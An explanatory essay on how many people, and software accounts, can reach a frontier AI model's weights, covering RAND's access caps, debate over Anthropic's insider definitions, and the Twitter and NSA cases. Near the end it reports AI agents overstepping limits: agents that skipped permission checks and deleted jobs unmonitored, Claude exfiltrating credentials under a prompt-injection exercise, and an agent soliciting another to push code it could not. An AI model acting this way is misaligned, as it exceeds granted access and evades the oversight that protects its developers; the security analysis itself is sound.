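# Who can reach a frontier AI model's weights: counting access holders beyond named researchers

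## What does it mean to have access to a model's weights?

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude, has an architecture and weights. The architecture is a design for a network of simple calculations, and the weights are the numbers used in those calculations. The weights start out random, and training software adjusts them repeatedly until the network is good at its task. Whatever the model has learned is stored in them. AI Central's *What “Open-Weight AI” Means* puts the number of weights in the billions, and in the hundreds of billions for a model the size of Meta's Llama 4.

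The companies with the strongest ("frontier") models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, keep the weights secret and let customers use the models over the internet. Anyone who got a copy of the weights could run and alter the model without the company's involvement. People who try to estimate how likely such a leak is often begin by counting the people who have access to the weights. That number is hard to determine, mostly because "access" can mean several different things.

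### A file, and computers to run it on

A model's weights are stored as one or more files. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the standard reference on the subject, by the US policy research organization RAND, reports that frontier models can reach terabytes in size. Elon Musk has said that Grok 4, a model from his company xAI, has three trillion weights. These would take up 3 terabytes at one byte each, or 1.5 terabytes at half a byte each, which still gives decent performance. That much data is hard to send over a company network unnoticed, and RAND counts the size as an advantage for the defender, but it also fits on a portable hard drive.

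A thief might not need the whole file. Many large models use a "mixture of experts", a design in which only some parts of the network process any given word, and RAND warns that even a quarter of the weights might carry dangerous capabilities. It advises assuming that the useful part is at most a tenth of the file.

Producing such a file from scratch takes training data, research know-how and a great deal of computing. Training reportedly cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models. Using the finished file takes far less. According to RAND, a thief needs computers to run the model and knowledge of its architecture. Running a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words) in 2024. The architecture is harder to keep secret than the weights, and an expert might work it out from the file's structure anyway.

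Open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights on purpose, show that someone with a model's weights needs little else to use it. ByteByteGo's *How Open-Weight Models Changed the AI Landscape* explains that anyone can download these models, run them on their own hardware and adjust them with their own data, usually without seeing the training data or the full training code. A thief with a secret model's weights can do the same, and so can everyone else if the thief posts the file online. Leading models have already leaked irreversibly, once for certain and perhaps twice by RAND's count. The reports RAND cites concern a Meta model in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in early 2024.

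A model's weights leave a company only when a person or program copies a file, because nobody can recite three trillion numbers. One can therefore at least try to count who has access, by listing the places where the file is stored and the people who can get at it there. Access to a company's research ideas is harder to count because they are scattered across code, documents and people's memories, and Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* that a brief conversation can give some of them away.

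### Where the copies are

During training, a model's weights sit in the memory of a training cluster, which is thousands of chips working together. Machines in a cluster that size often break down, so the training software regularly saves the weights to storage. Each saved copy is called a checkpoint. An early checkpoint is nearly useless to a thief, but one from the last days of training may be about as good as the final model.

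When training ends, the company copies the weights to research servers, where staff test the model and fine-tune it (train it a little further for some purpose), and to servers for the company's own use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes the company's internal use of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and mentions other models that it runs only internally. A model can therefore have many copies, and many staff working with them, before the public knows it exists.

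After a model is released, the inference servers that answer customers' questions need its weights, either whole on one machine or divided among several. A company with customers around the world runs these servers in many data centers, some owned by cloud providers. Sometimes another organization runs the model on its own premises, which puts a full copy in a building the developer does not control.

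RAND lists five environments that need protection: training, research, internal use, public use and other organizations' premises. The same report separately lists backups and forgotten files among the routes of attack. For example, a research team makes a local copy that the security team doesn't know about, or a "temporary" copy remains after the project ends. Different people look after each of these places, and the team that trained the model may never have met most of those people.

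### Five powers over the weights

A person at one of these places could have any of at least five kinds of access, and these differ greatly in how much they would help a thief.

**Querying** a model means sending it text and receiving its answer, as every customer does. The weights stay on the server, even when the user is unauthorized. In April 2026 Anthropic learned that a few contractors at data-labelling firms had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a credential that lets software send queries. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the route stayed open for several weeks, and for about two of them it gave access to Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models. Nobody took any weights. Answers do carry a little information about the weights, and researchers have used ordinary customer access to extract one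 component, the embedding matrices, from several OpenAI models. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed about whether someone could extract a whole model this way, with answers ranging from "very easy" to "obviously infeasible".

**Running code beside the weights.** A researcher who fine-tunes a model needs more than its answers, but she doesn't necessarily need to see its weights. RAND describes an interface with two functions that would let her improve the model without seeing them. One passes her input forward through the network and returns the result, and the other passes her corrections backward.

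However, even a seemingly harmless function that returns one weight by its position in the file can expose the whole model if a loop calls it three trillion times. An alternative in the same report is to let researchers run any code they like but cap how much data they can take out, for instance at 1 gigabyte per person per month. At that rate, one dishonest researcher would need about 83 years to take out a 1-terabyte file. Ten working together would need about eight years, or ten months if they needed only a tenth of the file.

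Someone with read access to the weights can open the file and look at the numbers. People who study what goes on inside a network often work this way, and RAND notes that popular software for debugging and interpretability research gives its users the full weights. On an ordinary computer, anyone who can read a file can also copy it elsewhere. Preventing this requires special surroundings, such as a room whose computers have no outside connection and which no storage device may enter or leave. Engineers in that room can read everything but take almost nothing out.

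**Copying out** means putting a usable copy of the weights somewhere beyond the developer's control, which is what a thief wants to do. Honest staff need a similar ability, because someone has to send the full weights to each new data center the company opens. RAND recommends that several people, including a senior executive, approve every such transfer. If nobody checked the destination, the same mechanism could be used to send a copy to an unauthorized site.

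**Granting** is the power to decide who gets the other powers. OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* describes an internal service, AccessManager, that sends each request for a sensitive resource, including model weights, to approvers designated by company policy. Those approvers can grant access. Anyone who can rewrite the policies, or change the software that enforces them, can presumably do the same unless another control prevents it.

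Suppose a developer employs a researcher and an administrator. The researcher works with the new model every day and is on the company's list of people with access, but she can only query the model and run approved code alongside it. The administrator maintains the permission system. He has never opened the weights, has no reason to, and is not on the list, but he could add his own account, or someone else's, to the group that may copy them. A count of named researchers would include her and miss him, even though he could obtain the weights within hours and she could not.

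### Authorized and effective access

The researcher has authorized access, meaning the developer has given them permission to use, read or copy the weights. The administrator has effective access, meaning they can in practice obtain a usable copy, alone or with a few others, whether or not they have permission. Some people have both, such as the engineer who sends the weights to new data centers.

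Authorized access is easy to establish because the developer keeps records of it, but deciding who has effective access takes judgment. The administrator could reach the weights in a few minutes using what he already knows. A gifted programmer in another department might also reach them, but only if she first discovered an unknown flaw in the company's software, which could take her months or never happen. It would be odd to treat these two cases alike, but no natural boundary lies between them, so anyone who counts has to decide where to draw one. The words "together with a few others" add a complication, because when a transfer needs two approvals, the two approvers can take the weights together even though neither can do so alone.

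Some people have permanent access, while others must request it each time they need it. OpenAI says it aims for "time-bound" access with the least privilege a task requires, and RAND wants nobody to have persistent access once a company sets out to defend against its own insiders. With time-bound access, an engineer might request two hours to repair a server, get approval, and lose the permission when the time is up.

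When people must request temporary access to the weights, the number who have it at a given moment, such as a quiet Sunday night, may be zero. Over a year, the number with access includes everyone who could ask and expect a yes, and this larger number is the better guide to the chance of a leak during that year. Two hours of access is more than enough to copy the weights, since 1.5 terabytes takes 20 minutes to transfer over a link of ten gigabits per second, which is ordinary inside a data center. Temporary access does force a would-be thief to make a recorded request to an approver. That should lower the chance that any one person tries to steal the weights or gets away with it, but it does less to reduce the number of people who could.

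### Insiders, and why people count them

Security specialists call people in these positions insiders. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency, defines an insider as any person who has or had authorized access to, or knowledge of, an organization's resources. Those resources include buildings, networks, equipment and information. An insider threat is the potential for an insider to use that access or understanding to do harm, on purpose or by accident. CISA published its guide to insider threats in 2020 and released a revised edition in September 2026 with new material on remote work and AI, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Updates Insider Threat Guide*.

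The definition of an insider is broad. The administrator is an insider because the company gives him access to its systems, whether or not he is on its list of people with access to the weights. The definition also covers former staff, because it includes people who "had" access. They matter because of their "knowledge", since an engineer who left last spring may still remember where the backups are. People disagree about whether employees of a cloud provider or another partner count as the AI developer's insiders.

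The reason to count insiders is that more people with access means more chances for something to go wrong. Any of them might sell the weights, give them away out of conviction, give in to a threat, or be deceived. RAND points out that a foreign agent can pose as a campaigner for openness to an employee who thinks the company is too secretive. Much of the risk from insiders comes from mistakes or stolen passwords rather than bad intent. An outside hacker who takes over an administrator's account can do whatever the administrator could, so the number of people with access also affects the risk of outside attacks.

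If each person with access has a small and similar chance of causing a leak, doubling the number of people roughly doubles the chance of a leak. RAND follows the same logic when it calls reducing the number of people with authorized access a critical part of protection against insiders, and it proposes numerical caps.

But the caps apply to people the developer has authorized, so they would leave out the administrator unless he also had permission to use the weights. The multiplication works with any number, so it doesn't settle whether to count the people on the developer's list or everyone who could in practice get the file.

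## Whom do AI developers and security experts count today?

Few public documents give any figure for how many people have, or should have, access to a frontier model's weights. RAND's 2024 report does, by recommending caps on how many people a developer authorizes. Anthropic has published unusually detailed definitions of which insiders it tries to stop, which led to a public argument over whether one phrase covered fewer than a hundred people or a few thousand.

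### RAND's caps

RAND's report draws on published research and interviews with specialists in cybersecurity, AI and national security. It sorts defenses into five security levels by the attackers they should stop, from amateurs at Level 1 to the most capable states making an all-out effort at Level 5. The caps are part of Level 3, which is meant to stop criminal gangs and a company's own insiders.

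At that level, RAND would allow at most 100 people output-limited access, meaning they can work with the weights but take only a little data out. At most 50 could have direct access, and only on an isolated network. At most 20 could make copies. No third-party service would have access.

These groups total 170 people if nobody belongs to more than one, but they pose very different risks. With an output limit of 1 gigabyte per person per month, the figure RAND uses as an example, all 100 people in the largest group would together need ten months to take out a 1-terabyte file. Any one of the 20 people who can make copies could do it within the hour, unless colleagues had to approve the transfer.

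The caps are round numbers based on judgment, and nobody has data showing that direct access becomes unsafe above 50 people. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed about whether a company could cut the number of authorized people further, to the "low tens".

Restricting access is difficult because researchers need the weights for their work. In a later debate about Anthropic's policy, one participant described what really strict control might involve. A randomly chosen colleague would inspect all of a researcher's code and commands before she did anything unusual with the weights, and neither the office nor the data center would have an internet connection. These measures would hinder a company's daily work while it was racing its rivals.

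RAND's caps apply only to people whom the developer authorizes. Besides the administrator from the earlier example, they exclude backup operators, server technicians, and the engineers who update the servers' software, unless the developer has authorized them too. RAND discusses several of these routes to the weights elsewhere in its report but doesn't cap the number of people who could use them.

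The rule against third-party access in effect sets the number of cloud providers with access at zero. But Anthropic lists the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft among the places where customers can use Claude Opus 4.6. A count that assumes no outside service is involved doesn't describe this arrangement, whether or not staff at those companies could physically extract the weights.

### Anthropic's "sophisticated insiders"

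Anthropic states which attackers it tries to stop and which it doesn't, and this has become the main public evidence of whom the company counts. It doesn't publish a cap on the number of people with access.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* is the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. The May 2025 version grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Under the ASL-3 Security Standard, Anthropic aimed to be "highly protected" against most attackers who might try to steal a model's weights, including hacktivists, criminal groups, terrorists, corporate espionage teams and "internal employees." The standard excluded about ten non-state groups with the resources of a state, as well as state programs that specifically target the company.

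A footnote to "internal employees" then removed many of them again. It distinguishes two kinds of insider:

- A **basic insider** has neither permanent nor time-limited access to "systems that process model weights". Anthropic promised robust controls against the risk from these people.
- A **sophisticated insider** has permanent access to such systems or can request time-limited access. Anthropic put these people out of scope.

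The labels "sophisticated insider" and "basic insider" are misleading because they are unrelated to skill. A new engineer counts as sophisticated if they hold a routine permission, and an expert hacker in the sales department counts as basic.

The phrase "can request" widens the group of sophisticated insiders to include people without permanent access. According to its record of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) planned in October 2024 to replace permanent high-privilege access to weights with temporary access, which would require a justification, a hardware key and a colleague's approval. That change wouldn't shrink the group, because employees who can request access still belong to it. The footnote also doesn't specify whether a request must have a good chance of success. If any employee may file one, a literal reading would include the entire staff.

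Until May 2025, the policy had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", so the change widened the exclusion considerably. Anthropic called it a minor revision and gave two reasons. For chemical and biological weapons, the company worried about large numbers of people using a model without safeguards. It thought a universal jailbreak, a method of getting around the public product's safeguards, was more likely to cause this than theft. For AI that automates AI research, it worried mainly about the AI sabotaging the company from inside, which requires no theft.

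As part of its first reason, Anthropic also wrote that the "relatively small number of employees who might be capable of model theft" did not significantly affect the risk. So the company had at least a rough number in mind, but did not publish it.

The employees in that sentence are also a different group from the one in the footnote. A researcher who can query a new model and run approved code beside it has permanent access to a system that processes weights. Anthropic's definition would therefore count her as a sophisticated insider, even though she may be unable to copy the weights. Its reason for not worrying about the group would not apply to her.

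### Greenblatt's objection

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, criticized the change nine days after it took effect. Anthropic had just announced that it was activating its ASL-3 protections with the release of Claude Opus 4. It described the security part as protection against non-state attackers and listed two-party authorization among the measures.

Greenblatt pointed out that outsiders did not know what "systems that process model weights" meant or what fraction of employees could access them. He guessed that the phrase covered anyone who could work with the weights other than through a trusted, restricted interface. That could be a large share of the technical staff, in which case Anthropic had significantly lowered its required security.

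He also doubted that a company could exclude this many insiders and still be highly protected against organized criminals, who typically break in by hacking an employee and using their access. I found no answer to this objection in Anthropic's published reasons.

 Those reasons concern what employees might do on purpose, and a hacked employee does nothing on purpose.

Greenblatt also rejected the reasons themselves. Someone might steal a model for its commercial value, and it could then spread to people who want weapons. A less careful company could use a stolen model to speed up its own AI research. He added that employees who understand security often judge it by asking how easily they could steal the weights themselves. If the company doesn't aim to stop them, they lose that simple test and a basis for complaining.

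He suspected that Anthropic had changed the wording because it couldn't meet the old standard, though he listed several ways it might have complied all along. He also thought other companies' security commitments were worse.

### Fewer than a hundred people, or thousands?

The argument resumed in November 2025, when Anthropic announced that Microsoft's data centers would host Claude, as Amazon's and Google's already did. Oliver Habryka, who runs the nonprofit Lightcone Infrastructure, argued that Anthropic was probably violating its own policy.

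The policy promises protection against corporate espionage teams. Amazon, Google and Microsoft run the machines that hold the weights, and they also build AI models. Habryka believed that if a senior executive at one of these companies backed a theft, an espionage team could get unlimited physical access to those machines, and a competent team could then extract the weights. He thought this unlikely, and put the chance that any of the three would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year at around 6%.

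Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied its ASL-3 protections in all its cloud environments and had made no exceptions. He said he couldn't discuss specific partnerships. According to Habryka, Clinton later added that the May exclusion of sophisticated insiders dealt with the concern.

Holden Karnofsky, who also works at Anthropic, likewise answered that Habryka's scenario was out of scope because of that exclusion. He cited CISA's definition to support a broad meaning of "insider".

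Habryka thought almost nobody would read the policy this way. He estimated that Karnofsky's definition of a sophisticated insider covered some 2,000 to 3,000 people, whereas Habryka and the people he had asked had imagined 50 to 100. That is 20 to 60 times as many people, and an estimate of leakage that multiplies headcount by a fixed chance per person would increase by the same factor.

The policy's text gives some support both for and against counting cloud providers' staff as insiders. The footnote is attached to the words "internal employees", Anthropic's explanation of the change also refers to employees, and a separate clause covers partners' premises. These details suggest that cloud staff are not insiders. But the definition is based on access to systems, and a cloud provider's staff plainly have some kind of access to the systems in their own buildings.

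Karnofsky replied that his definition would cover more people inside Anthropic than outside it. He doubted that thousands of people at partner companies had authorized access to the weights. Habryka answered that authorization was irrelevant, since a thief is assumed to be willing to act without it. He argued that the relevant people were those who could get at the machines, and that the policy's own wording was about machines.

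Karnofsky then said he had taken "sophisticated insider" to mean someone with authorized access to the weights themselves. He had asked around at the company but still wasn't sure why the policy was worded differently.

Under this narrower reading, anyone left out of the definition is among the attackers whom Anthropic undertakes to stop. Karnofsky thought this included partners' employees who have physical access to the machines but no authorized access to the weights. His impression was that Anthropic was highly protected against them, though he said that this wasn't his call and that he didn't know all the details of how the company had vetted its partners' security. Habryka remained doubtful.

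The same reading changes how the administrator who maintains the permission system is classified. If access to systems makes someone a sophisticated insider, he is probably one, and Anthropic promises nothing about him. If only authorized access to the weights counts, he is an ordinary employee whom the company says it can stop, which would be a bold promise because he could grant himself permission.

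None of the numbers in this exchange is a measurement. Habryka was estimating from outside Anthropic, and Karnofsky never offered a total. Habryka's final estimate was that hundreds of people had both the opportunity and a motive to take the weights, or perhaps only tens, depending on whom Anthropic had authorized at its partners.

### What Anthropic has published since

Karnofsky said he would argue for clearer wording in the next version of the policy, but Anthropic's February 2026 risk report kept the old definition. It defined sophisticated insiders as those who have permanent access, or can request time-limited access, to systems that process model weights. Anthropic did not specify whether a partner's staff can be insiders.

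Anthropic's justification for excluding these insiders did change. In May 2025 it argued that the dangers in question did not warrant protection against them. In February 2026 it wrote that defending against them, and against the most capable state attackers, would take "security investments beyond what we've currently achieved". The company was now also admitting that it couldn't reliably stop these insiders.

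The same report lists ten security controls, several of which bear on how many people could act alone. Only devices that Anthropic manages and has approved can log in to the systems that contain the weights, and people with privileged cloud accounts must log in again every hour. A second employee must approve any request for access to the weights, which should prevent a single sophisticated insider from stealing them just by requesting access. How much this rule prevents depends on who can approve requests and who can change the rule, and Anthropic redacted part of its note on this control. The report does not include the number of people who may request or approve access.

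Anthropic published its next risk report in August 2026. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a security blog, reviews the appendix on weights. Sophisticated insiders were still out of scope, as were states with novel attack chains. Anthropic stated that no frontier developer, itself included, currently met the bar of stopping them. It withheld caveats on six of its ten controls and did not say which six.

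Anthropic also expected its task to get harder, partly because it keeps adding computing capacity from providers whose security varies. Each new provider presumably brings more staff who work near the weights, so the number of people who might have effective access could grow even if the company authorized nobody new.

Meanwhile, the models have become more valuable to steal. The August report revealed that Anthropic has an internal model, Model 2, that is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 and that it does not plan to release. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz objected that the company was still taking only ASL-3 precautions even though the theft of this model would be extremely bad.

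Anthropic defines the people who need controls most broadly in its recommendations for the industry. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, considers AI that could replace the company's entire research staff or double the pace of AI progress. It recommends that developers of such systems be able to argue convincingly that even malicious insiders with the highest level of access would get no significant help in causing a catastrophe. This would probably require restrictions on both employees and contractors, including the chief executive and the most privileged technical staff. Protection against theft would probably need to be about as strong as RAND's Security Level 4, one step above the level with the caps.

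Anthropic says that it can't commit to following these recommendations unilaterally. Under the recommendations, developers bound by a credible safety regime would not need to regard one another as threats to their weights. The cloud companies' double role as Anthropic's hosts and competitors would then matter less, and the executives in Habryka's scenario might no longer be counted.

Anthropic plans to collect logs of all critical AI development work and have AI search them for worrying behavior by insiders, including "AI systems themselves", which a headcount of humans would miss. The August report describes an employee who gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started others that skipped permission checks, and none of them was monitored. Anthropic found out because one of the agents deleted many jobs. Nothing in the account suggests that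 the agents touched any weights, but it shows that one person's access can pass to several pieces of software without anyone else noticing.

### Other developers, and the missing number

Other developers have disclosed less about whom they count. OpenAI has described how its staff request access to sensitive resources and how designated approvers decide, but not how many people can request or approve access.

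Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, of May 2024, included a security level that barred people outside the "core research team" from reaching the raw weights on their own, except where the business needed it. Later versions refer to RAND's security levels instead. Meta's Frontier AI Framework, of February 2025, would restrict a high-risk model to a core research team and a critical-risk model to a small number of experts. Both companies started from the researchers, as a named list does, and the phrase "core research team" leaves unclear whether the engineers who run the storage systems are included.

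In its risk management framework of August 2025, xAI wrote that its security was sufficient to keep a motivated non-state actor from stealing critical information about its models, but it did not discuss its staff.

No frontier developer appears to have published the number of people who can reach its weights, whether by permission or in practice. Developers do publish figures about other groups of people. In its May 2025 policy, Anthropic expected to need 5 to 10% of its employees in security and related work. The Next Web reports, from the August 2026 document, that roughly 50,000 people had access to Anthropic's models through its human feedback platforms while the bioweapon filters were off. Those people could only query the models, not reach their weights.

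Developers have a reason to keep the names of access holders secret, since a spy could use a list to choose whom to approach. A rounded total would reveal much less, and it would show whether the number for Anthropic is closer to 50 or to 3,000.

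## Who inside the developer can reach the weights without being on the list?

The administrator who could add himself to the right group is one of many people at a developer whose access doesn't appear on any list of researchers. Several layers of software stand between a user and a file of weights on a company's servers. A directory checks who is logging in, a permission system decides what that person may do, a storage service hands over the file, and an operating system runs the program that opens it. The list of authorized people covers only what the permission system allows. Someone who controls a different layer may also be able to reach the weights, and companies grant that control for ordinary reasons, such as letting staff repair a broken server at any hour.

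OpenAI's June 2024 account of its research supercomputers shows how one developer arranged these layers. The machines ran on Microsoft's cloud, Azure. Staff logged in through Entra ID, Microsoft's directory of users, and a program called Kubernetes assigned their jobs to machines. The weights sat in storage accounts, and anyone who wanted access applied through AccessManager, which required approval from more than one colleague. Each of these systems needs people to run it. OpenAI did not disclose how many there were or what they could do alone, so the routes below are partly inferences from how such systems usually work.

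### The people who run the systems

Identity administrators manage the directory of users and groups. Companies usually give permissions to groups rather than individuals, so anyone who can add people to a group can give them its permissions. Support technicians who reset passwords and register replacement security keys could also give someone access, even if they can't change groups, by letting that person log in as someone already in the right group.

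Cluster administrators run Kubernetes or its equivalent. OpenAI used role-based rules to give each user and job only the permissions it needed. But an administrator with full permissions can usually start a job anywhere in the cluster under any identity its jobs use, and some of those identities must be able to load weights.

Storage administrators manage the systems that hold the weight files and can often change who may read them. If the company encrypts the files and another team holds the key, a storage administrator acting alone can copy only scrambled data. The people who run the key service then matter as much as the storage administrators.

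Engineers can also reach the weights through the software they write. To run a model, a program must load its weights into a chip's memory, usually unencrypted, where other code in the same program can read them. The researcher in the earlier example is allowed to run only approved code beside the model, but somebody wrote that code, and other people maintain the serving software and the libraries it depends on. These people can write code that reads the weights without having permission to read them directly.

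Code review makes this harder to do alone. At Anthropic, people review code before it enters the shared codebases. A Claude model also checks for mismatches between what a change is supposed to do and what it does, and automatic tests check, for example, that two machines meant to be isolated from each other still can't exchange traffic. An engineer under these rules has effective access only if a reviewer helps or misses the problem. Whether to count such an engineer as an access holder depends on how much one trusts the reviewers.

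The owners of the build and deployment system are in a stronger position. Their system needs powerful credentials to turn source code into running software and install it on the machines. OpenAI restricted who could create or start its infrastructure pipelines, because the pipelines could use secrets that most staff should not see. It also kept the intended configuration of its machines in files, and software enforced that configuration, usually several times a day. Such software reverses settings that people change by hand after logging in to a machine, so power shifts from them to the people who can change the files or the software that applies them.

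A failure in the permission system can lock a company out of its own directory, so many companies keep emergency accounts, also called break-glass accounts, that work when the normal login or approval service doesn't. Microsoft advises Entra ID customers to keep at least two, with the highest level of privilege. The few people who can use these accounts can do nearly anything, and one of them may be an operations manager who doesn't work on AI but has the key to the safe where the credentials are stored. In 2024, OpenAI acknowledged that research sometimes requires exceptions to the rules, with other controls to compensate, but it did not mention emergency accounts.

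Finally, security teams install software on laptops and servers to detect attacks. This software typically runs with very high privileges because it has to monitor other programs, and many products also let the team fetch files from a machine or run commands on it. Anthropic monitors its servers and staff devices with tools from both its own security team and vendors. Staff who can send commands through such a tool, or install a new version of it on every machine, may have a great deal of access to the weights, while analysts who only read the alerts have little. Monitoring meant to protect the weights from researchers is probably still worthwhile, even though it adds a few people to the count.

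These groups overlap. At a young company, the same engineer might administer the cluster, own the build system and know where the emergency password is. Adding up team sizes would count her three times. It would also include people who lack their team's usual access, such as a storage engineer with no rights over the accounts that hold weights, and would still miss others, such as backup operators.

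### What developers have disclosed since 2024

Both OpenAI and Anthropic announced in August 2026 that they had reduced this kind of access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a company-wide security effort that began in early April and took precedence over research where necessary. The company temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. The effort reduced the number of "human and automated accounts" that could get into systems holding weights or customer data at any time. Anthropic also retired old configurations and shared internal services.

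OpenAI's changes followed an incident that summer involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI reconfigured its research environment to remove shared services that might be vulnerable and to reduce standing privileges, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It said the work was costly and had delayed research.

Neither company published the number of accounts with permanent access before or after the cuts. Both removed that access from some accounts and kept operating, which suggests that until 2026 more accounts had it than the work required. The announcements are weaker evidence of how many people could reach the weights over a year, because those who lost permanent access may still be able to request access. Any figure from Anthropic would also have combined people with access to customer data and people with access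 to weights.

The phrase "human and automated accounts" also indicates that Anthropic reviewed the logins that software uses as well as those of its staff. A list of named researchers doesn't include the software logins.

### More than a thousand people at Twitter

The best-known case of unexpectedly broad internal access comes from Twitter. On July 15, 2020, hackers led by a 17-year-old took over the accounts of public figures and cryptocurrency firms and got more than $118,000 worth of bitcoin from users.

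Cooley, writing for New York University's law school about an investigation by the state's financial regulator, explains that the hackers phoned Twitter employees, claimed to work in the company's IT department, and persuaded four of them. TechTarget's *Twitter hackers posed as IT staff, used VPN issues as a lure* reports the regulator's finding that the first employee they compromised had no access to the tools that control accounts. Other employees did have access, and the hackers used their credentials to take control of 45 accounts.

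*More than 1,000 people at Twitter had ability to aid hack* (Reuters, 2020) reports that earlier that year more than 1,000 people, including some at contractors such as Cognizant, could use internal tools to change an account's settings and hand control of it to someone else. The figure comes from two former employees, who thought that too many people had this power. Twitter, which had about 4,900 employees at the end of 2019, declined to comment on the figure.

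There is no published estimate from before the hack to compare with the 1,000. Even after the hack, outsiders had to ask Twitter who had access. In August 2020, Rep. Comer's office (2020) wrote to Twitter's chief executive, Jack Dorsey, to request a list of all employees and contractors who could reset users' passwords.

A frontier developer could plausibly make the same mistake with an internal tool, because access to a useful tool spreads to everyone whose work it makes easier, including contractors. Twitter's number doesn't apply to model weights, though, because hardly anyone at an AI company needs to copy them on an ordinary day. Twitter needed many people to help users who were locked out of their accounts, since it had a huge number of users and some were always locked out. The ability to query an unreleased model, which many employees do need, is a closer equivalent to Twitter's tools.

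The case is also weaker evidence for counting access holders than it first appears. The hackers needed only a few people, and if Twitter had cut the number with access from 1,000 to 100, the hackers would still have had 100 people to call. A smaller group would have been easier to train and to equip with login methods that a caller can't trick them into giving away, which may have mattered more than the reduction itself. The first person the hackers deceived had no access to the tools, so even a perfect list of access holders would have left that person out.

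### The NSA's administrators

In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor who had worked as a system administrator at the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence agency, gave journalists a large collection of its secret documents. The NSA restricts each secret program's documents to people cleared for that program, but administrators could often reach files on the systems they ran that were not meant for them.

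Keith Alexander, then director of the NSA, said the agency had about 1,000 system administrators, most of them contractors. In August 2013 he told a conference in New York that the NSA planned to cut that number by about 90%, mainly by automating their work. If he thought the agency could manage with a tenth of its administrators, most of the access had been a convenience. But an audit by the Defense Department's inspector general, completed in 2016, found that the NSA had not effectively reduced the number of people with privileged access and had no reliable earlier count for comparison.

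A limit on outgoing data does more to stop someone stealing an AI developer's weights than it would have done to stop Snowden at the NSA, because he took many separate documents, each of which could be newsworthy by itself. In other respects, a developer is probably worse off than the NSA. Snowden had passed a government background investigation and held a top-secret clearance, and few private companies can examine their administrators that thoroughly.

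Having too few administrators also causes trouble. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) lists Terry Childs, then San Francisco's principal network engineer, alongside Snowden among past insiders. Childs had legitimate administrative access to the city's fiber-optic network and used it to deny others control over parts of it. Removing an administrator gives each remaining one more power and makes it less likely that a colleague would notice or could undo what one of them does.

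Automation, the NSA's chosen method, also affects the count, because a program that takes over an administrator's work needs the administrator's access, and someone has to control the program.

### Service accounts

Software routinely logs in to other software. A training job saves its checkpoints to storage, an inference server fetches the weights when it starts, and a backup program copies them at night. Each program uses a service account, which has permissions like an employee's account but identifies a program instead of a person. The program logs in with a credential it can present by itself, instead of a password and a security key.

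A person can use a service account's access if they can read its credential or issue a new one. They can also use it if they can change the code that runs under the account, because that code runs with the account's permissions. The permission system may also allow them to act as the account directly, which administrators sometimes arrange so that engineers can investigate faults. None of these routes gives the person permission over the weights in their own name.

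Suppose an inference server uses an account that can read the weights, and the company lists one engineer in its records as the account's owner. Eight engineers, including the owner, can change the server's code. Three administrators, one of whom is also one of the eight engineers, can issue new credentials for the account. Then 8 + 3 − 1 = 10 people control the account, and a list of researchers with access to the weights might include none of them. If each code change needs a colleague's approval, only the three administrators can act alone.

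In 2024, OpenAI treated service accounts as sensitive data, along with credentials and other secrets, and allowed only authorized users and programs to retrieve or modify them. A count of access holders should include those users.

Companies have many of these accounts. CyberArk, which sells software for managing them, reported in a 2025 survey that organizations had 82 machine identities for every human one, and that 42% of the machine identities had privileged or sensitive access. In 88% of the organizations, "privileged user" referred only to people. CyberArk has an interest in making the problem look large, and "machine identity" also covers certificates and devices. Still, the 88% figure suggests that many companies would leave service accounts off a list of privileged users.

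Machine identities should add to the count only the people who gain access to the weights through them. That number could be zero if the people who control the relevant accounts already have direct access. Multiplying the number of access holders by 82 would therefore be a mistake. At that ratio, a developer with 3,000 employees would have 246,000 machine identities, but nearly all of them would have nothing to do with weights, and the same ten people might control fifty that do.

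### When an AI agent counts

An AI agent is a model that software runs repeatedly, with access to tools such as a command line, until it finishes a task. Developers now use their own models this way for much of their work. Clinton reports in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle* that Claude writes about 80% of the code Anthropic merges into its codebase. An internal version of the company's Claude Tag product merges more than half of all code, although some entire codebases still require strict human approval. So the engineers whose code runs beside the weights may increasingly be directing an AI that writes it.

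Their permissions have grown too. Anthropic wrote in *How we contain Claude across products* that by the spring of 2026 it routinely gave Claude enough access to take down an internal service, an idea it would have rejected out of hand a year earlier. In its discussion of weight security for Mythos Preview, Anthropic also disclosed that it occasionally granted the model "relatively sensitive internal access", but it did not specify whether this included access to weights.

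An agent may work under its user's permissions or under an account of its own. Anthropic treats the choice as an open question and suspects the answer will be a mix of both. An agent that uses an employee's permissions adds no new account, but it gives outsiders another way to exploit the employee. In a February 2026 exercise, one of the company's researchers tricked a colleague into starting Claude with a malicious prompt that resembled routine instructions. In 24 of 25 attempts, Claude sent the colleague's cloud credentials to an outside address. Anthropic commented that a human contractor given the same script would have done the same. The agent did not add an access holder in this case, because the colleague whose credentials it sent was already in the count.

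Other cases are harder to trace back to a person. Clinton describes an agent that investigates faults in Anthropic's software. It had permission to write documents, post in company channels and read the logs, but not to change code. After an upgrade to its underlying model, it sent an unprompted message asking another Claude instance, which could write code, to push a fix. A human reviewer caught this, as the process intended. Clinton concluded that an agent's boundaries have to account for the other agents it can reach.

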